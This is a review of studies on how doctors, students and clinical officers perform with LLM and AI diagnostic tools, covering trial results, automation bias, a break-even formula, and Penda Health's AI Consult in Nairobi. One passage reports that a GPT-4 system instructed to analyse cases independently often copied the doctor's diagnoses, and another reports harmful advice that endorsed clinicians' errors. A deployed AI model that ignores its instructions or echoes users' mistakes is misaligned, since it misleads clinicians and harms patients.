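Some of the same researchers then changed how doctors worked with the model. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 doctors on the same six cases, using the same scale. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions to analyse the case, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and criticise both. A member of the team demonstrated the system at the start of each session, and the doctors had to paste in the whole case.

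In one group, the doctors read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, they first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and decided whether to revise. The second group's first answers also served as the baseline for doctors without AI.

Doctors scored 75% on average at baseline. The average rose by 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) to 85% when the AI went first, and by 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) to 82% when the doctor went first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group of doctors working with it.

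This baseline is a weaker comparison than a separate control group. Doctors may put less work into a first answer if they know they can revise it, and a second look at a case can improve the answer without any AI. The first problem is probably minor, because the baseline score of 75% was almost the same as the control group's 74% in the earlier trial.

The experiment did not establish which order is better. The overall difference was 3.0 points in favour of the AI going first (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had recruited only enough doctors to detect a difference of 10 points. AI first did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, but this was one of several secondary comparisons and needs repeating. It also differs from the pattern Vasey and colleagues found in imaging, where software more often helped when it came second.

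Doctors who answered first also influenced the model. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but often did not. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion would do better to send the model the case alone and add the doctor's answers only after it has replied.

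The AI's advice sometimes made doctors' answers worse. When doctors answered a case before reading the AI's response, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after they read it in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### A faster tool with no gain in accuracy

Prof. Valmed is an LLM tool, certified as a medical device in the European Union, that bases its answers on medical sources it retrieves. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to use either Prof. Valmed or their ordinary resources. About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. All were asked to diagnose three rare diseases from published case reports. One case was a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, who had ringing in the ears, progressive hearing loss, joint pain,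 blurred vision and red eyes.

Doctors with the tool put the right disease first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors without it. With roughly 120 answers in each group, a simple calculation gives an interval from about 14 points worse to 10 points better with the tool, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The right disease was among the doctor's three suggestions in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it, but the difference was not significant. Doctors were faster with the tool, taking an average of 94 seconds a case compared with 206 seconds without it.

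Prof. Valmed alone put the right disease first in 33.3% of cases, no more often than the doctors who worked without it, so they had little accuracy to gain from using it. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) compared the three tools on 60 other patient descriptions that gave only age, sex and symptoms. Prof. Valmed put the exact diagnosis first in 23% of them, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 27%, and OpenEvidence, a free tool for clinicians, in 35%. None of the differences between pairs of tools was significant. Symptoms alone may not be enough to identify many of these diseases, whichever tool a doctor uses.

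The doctors using Prof. Valmed had also answered each case before opening the tool. Their accuracy rose from 22% before using it to 33% after, and without a control group, that 11-point gain would have looked like the tool's effect. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, so it exceeded their accuracy by 24 points, up from 17.

Knitza was also senior author of an experiment with a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave three cases to 68 medical students in Marburg. Students who could use ChatGPT-4o put the right disease first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students with conventional resources. The researchers supplied the prompt, and students who left out part of the case had to enter it again.

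ChatGPT-4o alone was right in 71.6% of these cases, so it could help the students far more than Prof. Valmed could help the doctors. The cases described typical symptoms of well-known diseases. They also came from a public teaching website, so they may have been in the model's training data.

The students did slightly better than the model alone, which is rare in these experiments, but in one case their accuracy fell after they used the model. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which 73.5% of the students in the ChatGPT group diagnosed before using the model. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and afterwards only 52.9% of the group gave the right answer. Two students who asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease kept their correct diagnosis.

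### Emergency cases and a voice copilot

Ahn, Park and colleagues tested a tool called Ask Avo with 118 Korean doctors who had recently worked in emergency departments (*Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, 2025). One group received the AI's suggestions with a rationale, another received them without one, and the third worked without AI. The three written cases involved sudden worsening of chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive lung disease or Crohn's disease.

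Emergency specialists rated the appropriateness of the doctors' diagnoses on a five-point scale. The average was 4.07 with AI and 3.99 without it (p = 0.046). Ahn and colleagues don't report a confidence interval, but one calculated from their figures runs from about zero to 0.16 points, and even the upper end would be a small gain. The doctors without AI were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had chosen diseases that the tool covered, and two of them list affiliations with AVOMD, the company behind the tool. Including a rationale made no significant difference to doctors' trust in the advice or willingness to accept it.

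A newer kind of tool follows the consultation as it happens. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant from the company Medsys AI transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, supplemented by Spanish clinical guidelines. Medsys AI is among the authors' listed affiliations.

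The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis listed, the gain was 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1). Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

However, the doctors in this trial could not look anything up. In the 2026 version of Microsoft's test, doctors with references scored 14 points higher on the hard cases than doctors without them, slightly more than the gain from the copilot in this trial. The two studies used different cases and doctors, but a family doctor with a search engine might well have gained much of the same benefit.

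The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it, and 40% of the time when the assistant was off and the researchers generated its suggestions in the background. Doctors and the model often make the same mistakes independently, so overreliance can't account for all of the 57%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, and trials that insert errors on purpose measure overreliance more directly.

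### Why the results differ

The trials used different outcomes, so the sizes of the effects below are not directly comparable. The intervals marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Tool and users | Comparison | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early list of diseases, 34 GPs | Same GPs in an earlier session | Correct working diagnosis | Odds ratio 1.41 (1.13 to 1.77) |
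| GPT-4, 50 doctors | Usual resources | Score on 19-point scale | +2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Customised GPT-4 before the doctor's answer | Other group's first answers | Score on 19-point scale | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) |
| Customised GPT-4 after the doctor's answer | Same doctors' first answers | Score on 19-point scale | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Prof. Valmed, 82 doctors | Usual resources | Correct first diagnosis | −1.7 points (about −14 to 10) |
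| ChatGPT-4o, 68 students | Usual resources | Correct first diagnosis | Odds ratio 7.0 (3.8 to 14.4) |
| Ask Avo, 118 doctors | No AI | Rating out of 5 | +0.08 (about 0 to 0.16) |
| Voice copilot, 13 doctors | No references | Correct diagnosis among three | +12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |

Much of the variation depends on how much better the tool was than its users. Prof. Valmed was no more accurate than the doctors and did not improve their accuracy. ChatGPT-4o was more than twice as accurate as the unaided students and helped them greatly. But the doctors in the 2024 GPT-4 trial did not gain a lot even though the model alone scored 92%, so an accurate model does not guarantee a large improvement.

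The two GPT-4 trials are the most informative pair because they used the same cases and scoring scale. Unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the difference in results. That is plausible, but the doctors in their trial had also watched a demonstration, and about 39% of them used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the plain or customised version would separate these explanations.

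The most likely single cause is that the model received the whole case. Everett's doctors had to paste it in, the students had to redo incomplete prompts, and the voice assistant processed the entire consultation. All three groups improved, whereas in the 2024 trial each doctor decided what information to give GPT-4. If this explanation is right, connecting the model to the patient's record would help more than teaching doctors to write clever prompts.

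Training may also matter. The doctors in Goh's study had none, while the Spanish doctors had a 30-minute orientation and the London GPs took 20 to 40 minutes to learn their tool. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country as evidence that doctors may gain more from an LLM after structured teaching about AI.

The timing of the advice seems to matter less than any of these. Doctors benefited whether it came before their first impression, during the consultation or after they had committed to an answer. The only trial here that directly compared two timings found a small, uncertain difference.

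GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, and a newer one could offer doctors more help. The 2024 trial is still relevant because the doctors in it failed to use most of the advantage GPT-4 already had.

### What simulated cases leave out

In most of these experiments, as in many tests of software alone, someone else had already gathered the facts. Goh and colleagues give this as one reason GPT-4's high score should not be taken as support for using it without a doctor. Doctors in the London and Spanish trials had to take a history, so those results are more relevant to a clinic. But an actor can't have an ambiguous swelling for the doctor to feel, and a simulated patient is not in pain or struggling to remember when the symptoms began. Cusacovich and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the simulated patient had departed from its instructions in 16 of the 260 consultations.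 Excluding these did not change the main result.

The mix of cases also differs from ordinary practice. Nine of the London GPs said they would not expect to see so many serious or urgent patients in one session. Such a mix could exaggerate the benefit of a tool that helps mainly with difficult cases. In the Spanish trial, the assistant appeared to add 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and subtract 8 in the easiest. Those figures are unreliable because the researchers defined a hard case as one the unassisted doctors in the same trial got wrong. If those doctors were merely unlucky on a case, others would do better on it with or without help, and the reverse applies to cases that seemed easy. Even so, a tool that slightly distracts doctors in easy cases could do more harm than good in a clinic where most cases are easy.

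The doctors were volunteers, and those who sign up for an AI study probably like AI more than their colleagues do. Nearly all of Everett's participants specialised in internal medicine, and most worked at large teaching hospitals. Doctors in these experiments also lacked some of their usual help. In practice, a GP who is unsure can ask a colleague, or see the patient again in a week to check how the illness has developed.

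Kostopoulou and colleagues explain that researchers accept these limits because ordinary practice has no well-defined measure of diagnostic performance, and because diagnostic errors that lead to death or a hospital stay are too rare to measure in a small trial.

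## Experiments in which the advice is wrong

The Spanish trial of the voice copilot could not clearly separate overreliance from mistakes that the doctors would have made anyway. Other researchers have measured automation bias more directly, either by planting errors in the advice, so that they know which cases it might lead clinicians to get wrong, or by recording each clinician's answer before and after the advice appears.

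### Two kinds of error and how to count them

A clinician who acts on wrong advice makes a commission error, for instance by diagnosing cancer because the software marked a harmless shadow. A clinician who overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it makes an omission error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe both forms of automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions*, and they measured commission errors among 28 pathology specialists.

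The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with software. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The software was a working cell detector, and the researchers added no errors to its output.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a specialist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice, and in 29, a specialist who had been wrong gave a right answer after seeing right advice. Some of these changes may be chance, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. The software still brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average, so it improved one measure of accuracy while slightly worsening another. A ten-second countdown did not change the number of right answers lost, but the wrong answers that replaced them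 were further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19.

The 38 lost answers are 7% of the total, and Rosbach and colleagues cite a range of 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies. But this rate depends on how often the software errs as well as how readily people follow it, so a more accurate detector would probably lower it even if the specialists were no better at spotting errors.

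Two measures from Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines relative AI reliance as the share of wrong initial answers that people correct when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance as the share of right initial answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Researchers can calculate them only if they know what each person would have answered alone, and they did not record this in several of the best-known experiments.

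### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers said was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 ratings wrong.

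| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. The inexperienced ones were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

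The gaps in the table are larger than the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. Dratsch and colleagues report no ratings made without suggestions. If, for example, the very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions account for about 25 points of their gap and right suggestions for the other 12.

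People may follow wrong advice whether or not they think it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made physicians significantly less accurate under either label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust advice.

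Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues included an unaided baseline in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. Each participant read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

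Participants were right in 73% of judgements without AI. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a systematically biased one, which erred in a consistent pattern. Most of the loss was in specificity, so the biased model mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have. On these figures, a tool would do net harm if it behaved like the biased model in more than about one case in five.

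In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

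Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores for the leading diagnosis by about 37 points per affected case.

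The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by flawed AI advice after 20 hours of teaching. It can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Who follows it

Other experiments support Dratsch and colleagues' finding that less experienced clinicians are more vulnerable to wrong advice, though some of this evidence is very thin. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that marks possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The published percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees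 and six by trained clinicians. Both groups remained confident whether the software was right or wrong.

Clinicians may accept incorrect advice even when they trust it less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall. The dermatologists were judging skin images in their own specialty, which probably made it easier to reject bad suggestions.

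Wrong advice may affect a patient's management even when the diagnosis is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed their recommended management to follow the estimate. Scoring only the diagnosis would have missed these errors.

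### Missing what the machine missed

Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues measured omission errors among readers using a commercial AI mammography tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The tool's mistakes were real, but the researchers chose a set of cases with many of them, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

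The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often, at 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. That difference is too small to explain much of the fall, so the readers may have looked at some cancers and then dismissed them.

Dismissing an unmarked area is often reasonable. The tool marked every region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so the absence of a mark was evidence that a region was harmless. Dismissing unmarked areas saves time and prevents false alarms in most cases, but when the tool has missed a cancer, this habit leads the reader to miss it too.

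False alarms from the tool did less harm. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though it showed three marks. The AI gave two of those marks a score of 35% and the third 10%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. The readers may also have improved with practice, because the session with AI always came second.

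Chen's team recommends that makers focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but also that they avoid adding more marks. These aims conflict because lowering the cut-off to miss fewer cancers produces more marks. Readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over cases with none. Jabbour's participants were also poor at dismissing false positives, so the advice may not hold outside mammography.

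### Explanations, citations and warnings

A common proposal is to show clinicians explanations of the software's predictions so that they can spot bad reasoning. Jabbour's team gave 226 of their participants explanations with the predictions. When the model was biased, the explanations showed that it had relied on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Participants' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without explanations. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, but that the explanations seemingly had no effect on overreliance.

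Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested written explanations of AI diagnoses. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

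| What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

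The last column gives ranges because the results differed depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. All of these percentages include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

The last column shows that radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it more accurate. The reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured it.

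The clearer warning is that radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses often adopted the first one when it was wrong, even though the format seems to encourage considering alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. The result needs repeating, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven cases in this format, and in five and four cases in the other two. It also may not apply to every list, since the expert-checked lists in the London trial seemed to help GPs.

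Citations let a doctor check an AI system's advice, but they don't always stop the doctor from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an LLM system that answers dermatology questions and displays passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

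When the system was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of the cases where they thought a passage supported it and in 34% of the cases where they did not. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians abandoned their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported the system's answer and in only two of the 25 where they did not. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it is about the right disease or drug.

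The researchers didn't assign supportive passages at random. A persuasive wrong answer may lead a doctor both to see support in the passage and to change the diagnosis, so the citations may have caused only part of the difference. Checking the sources still didn't give doctors an independent test of the answer.

More direct warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether images had more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice whenever 60% of the cells were dark. On these images, participants warned that the AI could make errors were wrong 32% of the time, compared with 35% without the warning and 4% without AI. In a second phase, which tested whether participants had picked up the AI's bias, the warned group was wrong 15% of the time and the unwarned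 group 24%. The warning reduced the lasting effect of bad advice more than it helped people resist the advice when they received it. The task was far simpler than a diagnosis, so the results are weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to a warning during a consultation.

### When advice helps on balance

Whether a tool does more good than harm depends on how often it is right, how good its users already are, and how they respond to it. Let *a* be the clinician's accuracy alone and *q* the accuracy of the advice. Let *r* be the share of the clinician's errors that right advice corrects, and *m* the share of right answers that wrong advice spoils. In Schemmer's terms, *r* is relative AI reliance and *m* is one minus relative self-reliance. Then:

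Aided accuracy = *a* + *q*(1 − *a*)*r* − (1 − *q*)*am*

Suppose a clinician who is right 75% of the time sees 2,000 cases with advice that is right 90% of the time. Alone, the clinician gets 500 wrong. The advice is right in 450 of those, and if the clinician accepts it half the time (*r* = 0.5), the advice corrects 225 errors. The clinician gets the other 1,500 right, but the advice is wrong in 150 of them. If it changes the clinician's mind in 30% of those (*m* = 0.3), 45 right answers are lost. The net gain is 180 correct answers, or 9 percentage points.

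The advice breaks even when gains and losses are equal:

Break-even *q* = *am* ÷ [*am* + (1 − *a*)*r*]

For this clinician, the break-even accuracy is about 64%. The next table keeps *r* and *m* the same and varies the accuracy of the clinician and the advice. The middle columns give the change in the clinician's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Clinician's accuracy alone | Advice 50% accurate | Advice 80% accurate | Advice 90% accurate | Break-even accuracy of advice |
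|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.0 | +17.0 | +21.0 | 38% |
| 75% | −5.0 | +5.5 | +9.0 | 64% |
| 90% | −11.0 | −1.4 | +1.8 | 84% |

Advice that is less accurate than the clinician can still help, provided that the clinician accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice. If *r* and *m* are equal, meaning that the clinician can't tell good advice from bad, the break-even accuracy equals the clinician's own. The table also shows why a tool that helps trainees may slightly harm experts, though experts may be harder to mislead. If the clinician in the bottom row lost only 10% of right answers to wrong advice, the break-even accuracy would fall from 84% to 64%. Even excellent advice has no effect if clinicians ignore it, as some did with real patients in Nairobi.

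The formula assumes that the advice is equally accurate on the cases the clinician gets right and those the clinician gets wrong. This fails when the clinician and the system tend to err on the same cases. According to the published counts in the study by Chanda and colleagues, the system was right on 91% of the questions physicians had answered correctly but only 80% of those they had answered wrongly. With the physicians' *r* of 64% and *m* of 35%, the formula predicts an aided accuracy of 84.1%, but the actual figure was 82.6%. About half of the gap comes from the shared errors, and the rest from six right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones even though the system was right.

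When the advice and the clinician tend to get the same cases wrong, the advice corrects fewer of the clinician's errors but also misleads the clinician less often. The net effect can be small. In the example with 2,000 cases, the gain would drop from 9 points to 7.5 if the advice failed only on cases that the clinician would also get wrong.

Treating *r* and *m* as fixed is a bigger simplification. The experiments on lists and citations suggest that both can depend on how the software presents its answer, and Dratsch and colleagues found that susceptibility to wrong suggestions varied with experience. Even *a* could fall over the years if clinicians lose skill by relying on the software.

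### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

Researchers who plant errors in the advice usually plant many. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set and for half of the cases in the flawed-advice group of Qazi's trial. If advice is only 50% accurate, the formula predicts that the clinician in the middle row of the table would do worse with it than without it. A fall in overall accuracy under those conditions is weak evidence about a tool that is right 90% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also concludes that studies have not established how much harm reliance on AI causes.

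The number of errors matters less for estimating *m*, the chance that a wrong suggestion leads someone to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it could still bias the estimate. People who see many errors may become suspicious, so *m* could be higher in practice, where errors are rarer and clinicians have less reason to check. Planted errors may also be more or less convincing than the ones real software makes, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

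Wrong advice turned few correct diagnoses into errors in a trial where the AI was rarely wrong. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 paired readings. In 93 of those, the pathologist's assisted answer matched the AI's error, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Wrong advice therefore replaced 12 correct answers, compared with a net gain of roughly 450 correct answers with AI.

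Yet those 12 came from at most 39 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. That makes *m* at least 31%, close to the 35% in Chanda's study, where the system was wrong on about one question in eight. Both estimates rest on few cases, and some of the pathologists' answers could have changed by chance between sessions. Still, the estimates suggest that clinicians are not much better at resisting an AI's errors when those errors are rare. The pathologists lost few right answers because the AI was accurate and usually failed on cases that they also found hard.

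High error rates also occur outside experiments. The cell detector in Rosbach and colleagues' study made substantial errors on about half of the images, because many came from collections unlike the one used to train it. A hospital that buys a tool developed elsewhere could face the same problem. Errors can also cluster in one group of patients. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only half the time for one patient in ten. For those patients, a clinician with the values in the example would be five percentage points less accurate with the tool than without it.

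## One tool studied twice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. Since 2024, Penda's officers have had access to AI Consult, an LLM system inside the clinics' electronic records. Two studies have compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't. In the first, doctors who read the officers' notes found fewer errors by officers who had the tool. The second followed patients for two weeks and found no significant difference in outcomes between the two officer groups' patients.

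### From a button to a background check

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that Penda had already added decision support in 2019 and 2020, in the form of rule-based reminders for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, but the reminders covered only a small part of what an officer sees.

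The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, could advise on any case, but only when an officer clicked a button and chose a type of feedback. GPT-4o then wrote the advice. Officers often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). This meant it could not catch mistakes they didn't suspect. Between July and September 2024, officers used it in 47% of consultations.

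In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, in which officers had asked for advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but officers made no changes in response in 62%. In 362 cases, an officer kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance.

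The reviewers considered 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Some of the model's errors came from unfamiliarity with local practice. It read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Officers' final notes reflected 58% of the harmful responses, while the model's advice reduced only 22% of the risks in their original notes. The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. But when they audited the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake the officer had already made. An officer can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow helpful advice.

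The version used in both later studies dates from January 2025 and runs automatically. When an officer completes a section of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far except the patient's identity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

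NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check. It first tried running it when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. When the check ran too early, the model flagged gaps that the officer had not yet filled in. In one early test, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the next, half-finished section, which produced another red alert, and so on.

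Examples in the model's instructions set the threshold for each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because an officer can't choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. Penda initially treated gaps in the patient's history the same way. The model's requests for more history were reasonable, but there were so many red alerts that officers would have had to drastically change how they took notes to act on them all, so Penda relaxed the rule. It added the green tick after finding that officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

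### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers could count the alerts these officers would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 officers.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table covers visits from March 1 onward, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The table's error rates are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

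| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Because the raters didn't know which group a visit came from, this disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one. But it does make the absolute error rates doubtful, since other physicians might not have found errors in half of all treatments.

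Penda also called patients eight days after their visit and reached about 39% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group (p = 0.23). The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

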